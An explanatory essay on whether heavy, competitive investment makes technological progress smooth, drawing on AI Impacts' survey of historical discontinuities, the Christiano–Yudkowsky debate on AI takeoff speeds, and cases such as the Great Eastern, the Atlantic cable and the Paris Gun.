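# Does heavy investment make technological progress smooth? Effort and sudden advances, from ships to AI

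## How a jump in progress is measured

Some writers on technology and artificial intelligence claim that sudden jumps in a measure of performance happen mainly where few people are trying to improve it, and that heavy, competitive investment makes progress smooth. Does the history of technology support this claim?

The claim that heavy investment makes technological progress smooth became prominent through arguments about AI, where it matters a good deal whether the next advance will arrive on schedule or all at once. But most of the usable evidence comes from other technologies, such as ships, bridges and explosives. Interpreting that evidence requires a way to distinguish a jump from progress that is merely fast.

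A metric is the quantity being tracked, such as the weight of the largest ship or the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries current without resistance). A trend is the metric's past path, extended to predict its future values. A jump, which much of the literature calls a discontinuity, is a single advance that puts the metric at least ten years ahead of its past trend. A smaller departure from the trend is called a step. Jumps are measured in years rather than in units such as tonnes or degrees, so they can be compared across technologies as different as bridges and bombs.

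### Years ahead of trend

The ten-year line comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studied historical trends between 2015 and 2020 to learn how often technology had leapt. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure. For each new record, a researcher looked at the earlier data, decided whether growth had been linear or exponential, and chose the stretch of years over which that pattern seemed to hold. The past rate of progress was the average between the first and last points of that stretch, not a line of best fit. For a linear trend the rest is one division:

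years ahead of trend = (new value − predicted value) ÷ past yearly gain

Suppose the longest trip by a battery-powered boat was 100 km in 2000 and 140 km in 2010. The record rose by 4 km a year, so the trend predicts 160 km for 2015. If a new boat travels 300 km that year, it beats the prediction by 140 km. At 4 km a year, that puts it 35 years ahead of trend.

Another researcher might think the record had been growing by a constant percentage, about 3.4 percent a year. At that pace, it takes a little under 23 years to get from 140 km to 300 km. Five of those years had passed, so the boat was about 18 years ahead of the trend. This jump is half the size of the first estimate only because the researcher assumed a different trend.

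If the same boat had appeared in 2050, with no new record in between, the linear trend would have predicted exactly 300 km and the method would have registered no jump. AI Impacts accepts this consequence. It treats progress as on trend even if a century's worth arrives at once after a century of stagnation.

AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. Many of these jumps would not have surprised anyone who saw how sparse or noisy the earlier data were, so it also singled out robust jumps, which fell clearly outside any plausible extrapolation of the earlier trend. A researcher judged whether each jump was robust, without a statistical test.

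The measured size of a jump depends on the trend used for comparison. The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, was nearly 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, which starts around 10,000 BC and averages less than two centimetres a year. It was 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structures still standing at the time, where builders had added 22 metres in the decade to 1884. AI Impacts judged only the 54-year jump robust.

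### What the survey found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until its main results were in, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, gives the number as 37 at one point in her own write-up, so the count is a little soft. The totals are these:

| | All jumps | 100 years or more | Robust | Robust and 100 years or more |
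|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Separate events behind them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

There are more jumps than events because one event can cause jumps in several metrics. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, set a record for carrying passengers and another for carrying bombs.

Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century, and 53 produced smaller or less robust jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the ten: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first and second Atlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the 1919 Atlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

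About 32 percent of the trends had at least one large robust jump. Such jumps occurred only roughly once per thousand years of trend, but they accounted for about 14 percent of total progress in the average trend, and 38 percent among trends that had at least one.

Eighteen of the 38 trends had no jump of any kind. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of telecommunications links both rose without one. Some of the trends without jumps involved famous breakthroughs. AI Impacts looked at penicillin and found no sudden extra drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling.

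A jump on a metric is not the same as an important invention, and some people think measuring jumps misses the point for that reason. One commenter in a later online discussion complained that almost anything looks continuous with enough archival digging and enough variables, and that it would be better to ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. This is a fair objection to using jumps to judge a technology's consequences, but it has less bearing on whether effort makes progress on a metric smoother, because that claim is about the metric itself.

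Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. She offers this as a quick observation that should be checked. If it holds, a jump is often the start of a faster period rather than a one-off gain, and the number of jumps depends partly on convention. AI Impacts generally waited for two jumps in a row before accepting that a new, faster trend had begun, so the start of a fast period could count as two jumps.

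### How far to trust the numbers

AI Impacts searched for jumps by collecting around ninety suggestions from acquaintances, a question on Quora, a public bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. It followed up the ones for which it could find data, and around fifty remained unexamined or unfinished. Because it was looking for jumps, the group treats its 32 percent as a loose upper bound on the figure for an arbitrary technology. A few of the trends cover short periods and could have had jumps outside them, which biases the figure somewhat in the other direction.

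Missing records can also make ordinary progress look sudden. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts suspects that this only reflects how little anyone knows about earlier gins. Park and Magee (2016) point out in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* that a leap between two data points in a rapidly improving field may mean only that nobody recorded the products in between. They conclude that no known result demonstrates a statistically reliable jump in performance.

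Some apparent jumps may only reflect gaps in the historical record. The AI Impacts survey doesn't refute this, since which jumps counted as "robust" was a matter of judgement. But missing records are unlikely to explain every jump, since no one is going to find a forgotten explosive halfway between TNT and the atomic bomb.

Other researchers have seen steps where Park and Magee see steady exponential growth. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) cites Sood and Tellis's 2005 study of 14 technologies, whose performance rose in steps separated by periods of limited improvement. The 2026 paper adds that such findings depend on the attribute measured, the benchmark chosen and the time resolution of the data. For example, whether a technology's history appears to include a sudden advance can depend on whether the data has one point per century or one per year.

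Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the choice of curve, as it did with the boat. AI Impacts assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly followed something else. On that assumption, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships and their successors jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876. A hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a date at which it would become infinite, fits the same data with no jumps. This gives people some room to choose a curve that supports their view of whether a trend was smooth.

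### A rougher but less selective sample

Nuño Sempere, who had earlier studied jumps in ship size, tried to avoid the selection problem. In *A prior for technological discontinuities* he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, reasoning that its editors were probably not thinking about jumps when they compiled it. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged that 19 had a jump in their history, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the 50 (24 percent) as having a big jump.

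This method gives a fairer sample but doesn't measure progress. Sempere had no trend line for aviation, for example, and judged that the Wright brothers had made rapid and anomalous progress. To compare his figure with the stricter AI Impacts category, he guessed that a third of his 12 cases would prove large and robust on closer study, which makes 4 in 50, or 8 percent. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey offered a rough check based on the eight of Sempere's technologies that were also in the survey. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of them, all large and robust. The sample is tiny, but the guess of a third looks about right.

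Sempere later reposted the list in an online debate about AI. One person replied that 24 percent was a reasonable chance that a field will see a big jump at some point in its history. The debate, however, was specifically about a jump around the time AI systems first reach roughly human-level intelligence. Someone can give that a 5 percent chance and still accept the 24 percent estimate.

Sempere gave a technology roughly a 10 percent chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if it does have one, about a 1 percent chance each year of the jump happening. Together those imply a chance of about 1 percent in any given decade. For AI he raised the two estimates to 30 percent and 2 percent a year, though he said he was not doing so in a principled way. The reply argued for a still lower figure for AI because so much effort already goes into it, but this assumes that heavy investment makes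 progress smooth, which is the claim that needs testing.

### What nobody has counted

In her write-up, Grace lists the link between effort and jumps among the questions still to answer. She asks whether jumps are rarer when more effort goes more directly into a metric, and whether they come easily in trends that people don't care about.

The survey's published statistics cannot be used to test whether heavy investment makes progress smoother, because they include no measure of effort. The researchers left room in their working data for a guess at the effort behind each metric, on a scale of one to five, but they seem to have made one only for the Atlantic crossings. The closest published result is that jumps were most common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, which is at best an indirect sign of where people directed their effort.

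No one appears to have run the test since. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the AI Impacts survey to argue that large jumps are rare in highly optimised domains, and describes it as a search among metrics that people were optimising for. That description is generous, because AI Impacts classed 24 of its 38 metrics as features, meaning qualities that are good to have but are not close to the whole purpose of most of the work. The survey could support DeepMind's argument only if someone first sorted the metrics by how hard people were trying to improve them.

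Sorting them would require a more precise definition of effort than the everyday one. Effort is the money, skilled labour and equipment that people devote to improving a technology. Its aim matters as well as its amount, because a large effort may have little to do with the metric. If the metric is ship weight, for example, a shipping line can spend heavily for decades on vessels that earn more per voyage without anyone trying to build the heaviest ship afloat. Aimed effort is effort devoted to improving the metric itself, rather than something that affects it incidentally.

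A change in effort matters separately from the amount, since a field with a large budget may have had it for decades or only recently received it. A surge is a rise in effort that is large compared with everything previously spent on the problem. It could plausibly cause a jump even if steady spending prevents jumps. Sempere counted wartime radar as a jump and attributed its speed to massive state funding of parallel work. In the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one reader recalled that several of the AI Impacts jumps had come from sudden increases in investment. Another replied that forecasters should distinguish jumps in investment from jumps in the technology, since forecasters can often judge whether spending is about to rise sharply.

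Finally, a measure of effort should account for how people divide it among projects. The same budget can pay for one enormous programme or for fifty rival teams, which may all be trying the same method. A neglected approach is a method that receives little effort although the wider problem receives a lot. When such a method produces a jump, someone who adds up spending on the whole problem will classify the case as heavy investment, while someone who looks only at the winning method will classify it as neglect.

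## The argument that effort smooths progress

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) made an influential argument that effort smooths progress, as part of a case that AI would become powerful gradually. He reasoned that people who build AI will be trying to make it useful, and that a quality people are trying to improve usually improves steadily. Sudden changes tend to come in qualities that nobody is working on. In human technology, he wrote, "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time".

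That claim is about what effort is aimed at. In a long written exchange in September 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to advance in abrupt leaps, Christiano put more weight on the amount of effort. He said it is easier to improve something on which people have spent little than something on which they have spent a lot. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* combines the two ideas when it describes large jumps as rare in "highly optimized domains", since such domains have both a lot of effort and a clear target.

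Christiano didn't think that effort rules out jumps. According to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave sudden AI progress about a one in three chance. Smooth progress can also be very fast. In Christiano's "slow" scenario, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now takes roughly 25 years to double.

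There are at least three separate reasons why effort might smooth progress, and they don't all predict the same thing.

### Averaging

DeepMind's argument starts from the scale of AI research, which has thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year in funding. When so much effort goes into improving one variable, the work will probably divide into many streams, each on a smaller problem. Some of these problems are substitutes, meaning that progress on one can make up for a lack of progress on another, so total progress is roughly the sum of the progress on each. As long as the streams don't all succeed or fail together, lucky results in some will offset unlucky results in others.

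Suppose a field's progress in a year is the sum of N independent contributions, each with mean m and standard deviation s (a measure of how far a contribution typically falls from the mean). The expected total is Nm. The standard deviation of the total is only s√N, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. Dividing one by the other gives the spread relative to expected progress:

relative spread = s√N ÷ Nm = s ÷ (m√N)

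Research contributions vary widely in size, so suppose their standard deviation, s, is twice their mean, m. With four contributions a year, the standard deviation of annual progress is 100 percent of the expected amount, so one standard deviation either way runs from no progress to double that amount. With 400 contributions a year, the standard deviation is 10 percent of the expected amount.

To finish a year ten years ahead of trend, the small field's progress must be ten standard deviations above the mean, and the large field's must be a hundred. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance of such a year is at most about 1 in 100 for the small field and 1 in 10,000 for the large one, whatever the distribution of the contributions. The real chances would usually be much lower.

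The calculation depends heavily on the contributions being independent. If each pair of the 400 contributions has a correlation of just 0.1, the relative spread is 64 percent instead of 10, and adding more projects can't bring it below 63 percent. The 400 projects then smooth progress about as well as ten independent ones would. How people divide their effort therefore matters, because fifty teams trying the same method will tend to succeed or get stuck together. DeepMind expects progress on different problems to be only "at least partially decorrelated", which is realistic but would smooth progress much less than the simple formula suggests.

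Averaging also does less to smooth progress when a few contributions are far larger than the rest. Suppose a typical project contributes 1 unit but one in 10,000 contributes 5,000. A field with 400 projects a year will have a breakthrough about every 25 years, each worth about 12 years of ordinary progress. A field with four projects a year will have one about every 2,500 years, worth 1,250 years of ordinary progress. Extra effort makes the jumps smaller relative to a year of ordinary progress, but also more frequent. A historian who studied a century of each field would expect about four jumps in the busy one and would probably find none in the neglected one. Counting jumps alone could therefore make effort look like a cause of them.

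Averaging also doesn't guarantee smoothness when the metric has a threshold, a level that one property must reach before the technology counts at all. An aircraft's range may grow by small, steady amounts every year, but the number of passengers it can carry across an ocean stays at zero until its range exceeds the ocean's width. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, transforms society.

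DeepMind's researchers find threshold effects the most compelling argument for future jumps in AI. Their example is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step. This only starts to help once the model is large enough. They point out that results with the technique improve smoothly as models grow, and that the threshold is just the point where it overtakes answering directly. They also argue that thresholds probably won't matter much, because other fields have them too and jumps there are still rare.

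This last step is weaker than it looks. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written while the group's historical survey was still under way, excludes metrics that go from zero to a positive number, because the first instance of anything is infinitely many years ahead of a flat trend. But a threshold can produce that kind of event. AI Impacts argues that a new ability of real importance would also cause a jump in some broader and older metric, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. By contrast, the first aeroplane took aeroplane width from zero to 40 feet, a jump of no importance. The defence is reasonable, although the group concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad metrics.

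Some problems are complements instead of substitutes, meaning that each limits the gain from solving the others. If a job has ten steps that each take an hour, making one step instantaneous only cuts the job to nine hours. DeepMind takes this as another reason to expect smooth progress. But improvements can also accumulate behind a bottleneck. If nine parts of a machine have been improving for years and it can't run without a tenth, supplying the tenth puts all those improvements to use at once.

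In 2021, Yudkowsky described an AI system that only starts working after someone tells its builders about a particular training trick. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he didn't expect it to happen to the best system in the world, because the leading teams have already found the tricks that give easy improvements.

### Easy gains and slightly worse versions

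Christiano's answer is that researchers compete for easy gains. They first try promising ideas that take little effort to test, so the more researchers there are, the sooner those ideas run out. DeepMind expects this to make it increasingly hard to find an insight that produces a large jump, even within a single subproblem.

Competition also encourages people to build intermediate versions of a technology. Christiano argued in 2018 that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so it usually comes first. He added that if a company can raise a given sum to train an AI system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum for a system that would merely transform the world, and to collect the profits in the meantime. The better system is then a smaller advance, because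 the cruder one has already raised the record.

AI Impacts makes a similar point about software. A company can copy a new audio player onto millions of machines at almost no cost, but on each machine it replaces one that was only slightly worse. The intermediate versions exist because someone found them worth building. In a field with only a few hobbyists, there may be no one to build them, and in that case the first good design improves on a very old record.

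Yudkowsky objects that an earlier version with most of a technology's ideas often has almost none of its effect. He says that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10 percent as many transactions. This is a good example of a missing precursor, but hardly anyone was investing in cryptocurrencies before Bitcoin, so it fits Christiano's claim at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

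A more useful counterexample would come from a field where many people had been spending heavily. Christiano offered a rough test for recognising one, which compares the size of an advance with the money behind it. He said he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than was spent on it, although a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case picked because it worked well.

The argument about easy gains is limited because people can only take the gains they look for. People in a field may spend enormous sums and still leave one cheap method untried, so its easy gains remain.

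### Surges in spending

Averaging and competition both describe what happens in a field with a given level of effort. The level can also change abruptly.

Suppose that performance rises by one unit whenever a field's cumulative spending doubles, and that cumulative spending in two fields, one small and one large, has been growing by 10 percent a year. Each field has then been gaining log₂(1.1), or about 0.14 units, a year. In a single year, a lot of new money raises the small field's total from 10 to 160, which is four doublings, and the large field's from 1,000 to 1,250, which is about a third of a doubling.

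| | Small field | Large field |
|---|---|---|
| Total spent beforehand | 10 | 1,000 |
| Spent in the previous year | 0.9 | 91 |
| Spent in the year of the increase | 150 | 250 |
| Gain in performance | 4 units | 0.32 units |
| Years of progress at the earlier rate | 29 | 2.3 |
| Spending needed to finish the year ten years ahead of trend | 18.5 | 1,850 |

The large field spends more in that year but gets less than a tenth of the improvement. The bottom row shows why past investment matters so much. To finish ten years ahead of trend, either field must fit eleven years of progress into one, which means multiplying its cumulative spending by 1.1¹¹, or about 2.85. A single rich newcomer might pay for that in the small field, but the large field would need a twentyfold rise in annual spending.

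These figures hold under any rule that makes performance depend only on the total spent so far, including the rule of one unit per doubling. A sixteenfold increase in that total delivers whatever would have taken 29 years at 10 percent growth. But the calculation probably overstates what a surge can achieve, because it assumes that money spent in one year buys as much progress as the same amount spent over decades. Researchers need time to learn from one experiment before they design the next.

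On a graph of performance against doublings of spending, both fields lie on the same straight line, but the small field's performance jumps when graphed against time. Progress can therefore be smooth in spending without being smooth in time. In this example, the only effect of a long history of investment is to make a surge too expensive for anyone to attempt; the relationship between money and results stays the same.

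Averaging and competition for easy gains lead to a stronger prediction, that heavy effort should also remove jumps from the graph of performance against spending. Researchers can use this to tell the explanations apart in a real case if someone recorded the spending. A jump that disappears when performance is plotted against cumulative spending came from a surge in spending. If the jump remains, somebody found something unusually good for the money.

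DeepMind assumes only that progress is smooth relative to inputs (computing power, research effort and data), not relative to calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, their abilities might improve sharply within a short period and still be on trend for the amount of research being done. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has a similar structure. It divides the gap in capabilities that AI still has to cover by the average speed of progress, which it calculates by simulating software research, hardware research and rising spending on training. Progress can speed up in such a model without a new paradigm.

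Christiano reasoned the same way in 2021 about Go, attributing AI's sudden progress at the game to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers. He also said that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. His argument therefore allows for jumps even in a field with a large budget, if that budget grows fast enough.

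The claim that progress is smooth relative to inputs is easier to defend than the claim that it is smooth over time, partly because it is harder to refute. Where spending records are poor, someone can always attribute a jump in progress to an unrecorded surge in spending.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Much of this dispute draws on an example from human evolution. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and humans have since developed language, mathematics and spacecraft. As Alexander presents Yudkowsky's case, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each involved roughly a fourfold increase in the number of neurons, but the first changed little while the second led to the conquest of the world. If a modest change to a brain can have such a large effect, perhaps a modest change to an AI system can too.

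Christiano replied that natural selection wasn't favouring the ability to do science or build on what earlier generations learned, because a chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on either. Selection favours traits that help an animal reproduce now, regardless of what might help its distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a great deal. Chimpanzees might therefore be only a few simple changes away from being much better at technology, without selection having favoured those changes. Christiano expects that reproductive fitness, which selection does favour, changed gradually.

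Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit from the start would not have had this jump, because it would have hired salespeople long before.

AI Impacts gives much the same answer. It considers it quite unclear whether humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids at prospering physically and socially in the short term, which is closer to what selection was favouring. If that's right, someone trying to produce human-like success could probably have made a recognisably human-like but somewhat less capable creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain. AI Impacts also doubts how much of the human advantage lies in individual brains, since much of it may come from language and other ways of pooling knowledge.

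Yudkowsky responds that the leap is evidence about the range of possible minds, whatever selection happened to favour. Natural selection works by adding genes, and only a limited number of them, so the changes that turned something like a chimpanzee into a human were fairly small. Yet they added an enormous number of abilities together. The mental machinery that selection produced for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be good enough for designing a nuclear plant. Since such small changes exist, AI researchers might come across one. He accepts that the path would look somewhat different for people aiming at general ability, but he sees no reason to assume it would be smooth.

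Christiano had tried to limit how much anyone could learn from the example. Suppose that before looking at the evidence you gave his story even odds, and that the story predicts a sudden human leap. Then observing the leap can at most double your confidence in any rival theory, because there was at least a 50 percent chance of seeing it anyway. The bound is correct, but it weakens if you give his story lower odds at the start, and Yudkowsky thinks theories that explain away awkward evidence often deserve rather low odds.

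The dispute helps to separate the aim of an effort from its size. Natural selection had been working on animals for hundreds of millions of years before humans appeared. If the amount of selection were enough to make progress smooth on every metric, human abilities should have arrived smoothly. Christiano's defence works only if aim matters, and it implies that a huge effort aimed at something other than a given metric does little to prevent a jump in that metric.

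### Is it aim that makes the difference?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, tried to make this testable in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that humans will continually pursue every simple yet powerful change to their AI systems.

The first question proved hard to interpret. In the discussion that followed, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, one commenter combined Ngo's two figures into an 85 percent chance that Christiano was wrong. Others pointed out that a yes to the first question could just as easily support Yudkowsky, since he expects to find simple changes with huge effects. Ngo explained that he meant changes that a short period of selection for culture, perhaps 100,000 years, could bring about. He wanted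 to know whether evolution had taken an unusual route to human abilities or whether every route includes a sudden jump.

Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. He assigned a 45 percent probability to the idea that selection doesn't favour culture directly, which would support Christiano's view. Language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and speakers may deceive while listeners may not reciprocate. Still, many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, possibly by helping relatives first.

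Ngo gave another 40 percent to the idea that culture isn't much use until an animal is already clever and sociable. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, a chain of learners lasts for about ten links on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it lasts for about twenty. So a small improvement in copying doubles how long a skill survives, and the benefit grows faster as copying nears perfection. An abrupt rise like this would come from the nature of culture itself, so selecting for culture wouldn't necessarily smooth it out. The remaining 15 percent went to the idea that culture is too complex for less intelligent species to acquire. Ngo called all of these very rough estimates.

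He also proposed a thought experiment in which breeders select, in each generation, the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Would the monkeys get there more gradually than humans did? Christiano would say yes, and Ngo leaned slightly towards no. The experiment would be a clean test of whether aiming for progress makes it more gradual, but nobody can run it.

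Rohin Shah, who was later first author on the DeepMind paper, thought they would get there more gradually, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. He would expect smooth progress in usefulness as long as humans kept judging AI systems by how useful they were, even if humans were as bad at improving things as evolution. He compared evolution to a student who wants to become a great physicist. After learning a lot of physics, the student could pick up abstract algebra much faster than a typical beginner, so their algebra would appear to jump while their physics improved steadily. It would be odd to call the jump an oversight in how the student learned algebra, because the student was trying to learn physics.

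Shah's example shows how a jump can appear on a metric that nobody is aiming at, but it doesn't show that aiming at a metric prevents jumps. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the same dispute, argues that aiming at a metric may make jumps in it more likely. Evolution and gradient descent (the method that adjusts most modern AI systems during training) both make small changes in whichever direction gives the fastest local improvement. A process that looks for the steepest slope in some quantity is more likely to reach a sudden change in that quantity than one that wanders or looks for something else. The essay also argues that AI researchers may not be aiming at intelligence at all, since they optimise a collection of narrow stand-ins for it.

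One reply to the essay suggests that selection for general intelligence may have begun very late, and that progress after that was continuous but quick by evolutionary standards. If so, the human example is little evidence for or against sudden jumps. That is probably the safest conclusion, because the example is a single event that nobody observed.

Ngo's second question, whether people will pursue every simple and powerful improvement, is easier to connect with the history of technology. Aiming for a goal only helps if people can tell which direction to go in, and he thinks they may spend long periods going the wrong way. His example is AI itself, which dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. While a field ignores a good idea, the computers and other resources for exploiting it keep improving, so the idea has a larger effect when someone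 finally takes it up. Shah answered that humans, whatever their faults, are far better than evolution at working towards distant goals. He also noted that a deeper understanding can lead to more fundamental insights and so to larger jumps, which is a problem for anyone who blames jumps on stupidity.

The effect of spending may then depend on how it interacts with ideas. In Ngo's account, if computing power can substitute for insight, its steady growth will smooth over the irregular arrival of new ideas. If the two are complements, an insight is worth more when there is more computing power to use it with, so a discovery that comes late, in a field with plenty of computing power, causes a bigger jump than it would have in a field with little. His best guess was that computing power used to substitute for insight in AI but may now complement it. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that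 heavy investment makes progress smooth, because spending on computing power could enlarge the jumps that come from new ideas.

AI Impacts suggests that recent AI progress could provide more direct evidence than evolution does. The group says it would expect more jumps around the development of human-level AI if recent progress included at least one large jump on a metric that people had already been working to improve. It considers the claim that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system. It asks whether anyone had cared enough about that ability to put effort into it, but had not investigated.

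## Giant ships, the Atlantic cable and the Paris Gun

If neglect makes jumps likely, the clearest examples should be records that few people were trying to break. The SS Great Eastern, the largest single ship in the AI Impacts survey, looks like one. Launched in 1858, it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, a British engineer known for his railways and bridges, designed it with the shipbuilder John Scott Russell for a private steamship company. The company wanted a ship this large so that it could take 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling.

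AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts the Great Eastern 416 years ahead of trend in carrying capacity and 407 years ahead in weight. AI Impacts based the trend on the Royal Navy's largest warships because it had no long series for ships in general. The warships are a reasonable stand-in, since the liner Persia, the largest ship in the world three years before the Great Eastern, was only about 4 percent bigger than the largest of them.

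Measured against a hyperbolic trend, the Great Eastern was only 11 years ahead in capacity and 13 in weight. But the hyperbola that fits the navy's tonnage becomes infinite in about 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than 11 years ahead of it. The curve also soon proved badly wrong. In 1889, about 20 years after the curve becomes infinite, the new liner City of Paris measured 10,499 gross tons (a measure of internal volume), compared with 18,915 for the Great Eastern.

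Iron helped make the 692-foot Great Eastern possible. Wooden hulls were close to their limit, and the navy's longest wooden frigates, at about 335 feet, strained until their seams opened. But the Persia also had an iron hull, so iron doesn't explain why only Brunel built a giant ship.

Other shipowners had good reason not to. The Great Eastern's American voyage took in $120,000, but the company had expected $700,000. After $72,000 in overheads, the remainder would have covered less than ten days' interest on the company's debts. The ship was designed for the route to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic to use it there. When a rock tore an 83-foot gash in its hull, no American dry dock was big enough for the repair. The owners sold it in 1864, after years of losses.

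No one built a longer ship than the Great Eastern until 1899, or one with a greater gross tonnage until 1901. By then liner companies were competing, and records rose in smaller increments. Figures from AI Impacts and The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* show leading liners growing from 14,349 gross tons in 1897 to 17,274 in 1899, 21,035 in 1901 and 31,938 with the Mauretania in 1907. Size more than doubled in ten years, but in several steps. Sempere, in *Discontinuous Progress in technological trends*, puts the Great Eastern about 40 years ahead on length and says that competition between the companies then prevented further jumps. An article from the time of the liner Aquitania, in the Maritime History of the Great Lakes archive, says size records fell with "persistent regularity" for seventy years, except while the Great Eastern existed.

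This is fairly good evidence for the smoothing claim, because it compares the same metric with and without competition. The navy's own record fits the claim less well. Admirals had wanted bigger ships since the seventeenth century because these carried more guns and were harder to sink, so their effort was at least partly aimed at size. Yet their ships still produced jumps of up to 77 years when measured against the usual linear or exponential trend.

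### The Atlantic cables

The Atlantic cable transformed the speed of transatlantic messages, which is what Cyrus Field, an American businessman, had set out to improve. In the 1850s, a message took about nine days to cross the Atlantic on the fastest ships, and Field wanted to send it by telegraph instead. According to The Durango Herald, the American and British governments backed his first attempt in 1857. The third attempt succeeded in August 1858.

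AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts this cable 2,085 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message. The improvement was much smaller for long messages. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to transmit and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). Grace (2020) calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. At the speed of Buchanan's reply, a ship would have been faster only for messages a little over 3,000 words or longer. One engineer tried to strengthen the weak signals by raising the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after only 400 messages.

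The next working cable came eight years later, delayed mostly by a lack of money. The public had lost confidence, and Field couldn't raise enough capital until 1864, when Thomas Brassey and John Pender helped him. In 1865, the Great Eastern set out with a new cable, which snapped after 1,062 miles. Field then formed another company, and the same ship completed the link in July 1866. The 1866 cable was profitable right away, and AI Impacts puts it 1,335 years ahead of trend.

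Better funding would probably have brought the second cable forward, but there is little reason to think it would have made the initial jump much smaller. A cable that stops halfway across an ocean delivers nothing, so years of progress with telegraphs on land didn't count on this metric. The closest intermediate step would have been to telegraph a message to the coast and then ship it across the narrowest part of the ocean. The cable route between Ireland and Newfoundland was roughly 2,000 miles, which a ship travelling at 14 knots would cover in about five days. Such a service could have saved about four days out of nine, while the cable reduced the time for a short message to hours. Grace likewise suspects that Field's persistence changed the date of the telegraph by years but hardly affected the size of the jump.

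Transatlantic speed wasn't a neglected goal either, since shipping lines had been gradually speeding up their crossings for about two decades. But the telegraph was a neglected approach to that goal, and Field had to keep finding new investors for it.

The choice of metric matters here too. AI Impacts expected message speed across one ocean to be more prone to jumps than message speed in general, because the narrower metric excludes anything that only works on land or over short distances. The survey found no jumps in telecommunications capacity over a period that includes both cables. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) tracks that capacity as bandwidth multiplied by distance, from 1840 to 2015. AI Impacts has since warned of uncorrected errors in that work, but doubts that they affect the conclusion. The smooth record doesn't contradict the jump in message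 speed, because bandwidth doesn't measure delay.

### The Paris Gun

In 1918, the German army shelled Paris from about 75 miles away with the Paris Gun, whose shells rose about 25 miles. Grace gives the previous altitude record as about one mile, reached by another German gun. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) puts the Paris Gun 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude reached by man-made objects.

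The army wanted to frighten Parisians, not set an altitude record, but a shell has to climb very high to travel that far. The gun was a poor way to destroy things. According to *Paris Gun begins bombardment of Paris*, three guns fired 351 shells between March and August, killing 256 people. Each shell carried 7 kg of explosive, and the crews had to replace a barrel after 65 shots. On this account, other armies could perhaps have reached similar heights earlier but had no reason to pay for it.

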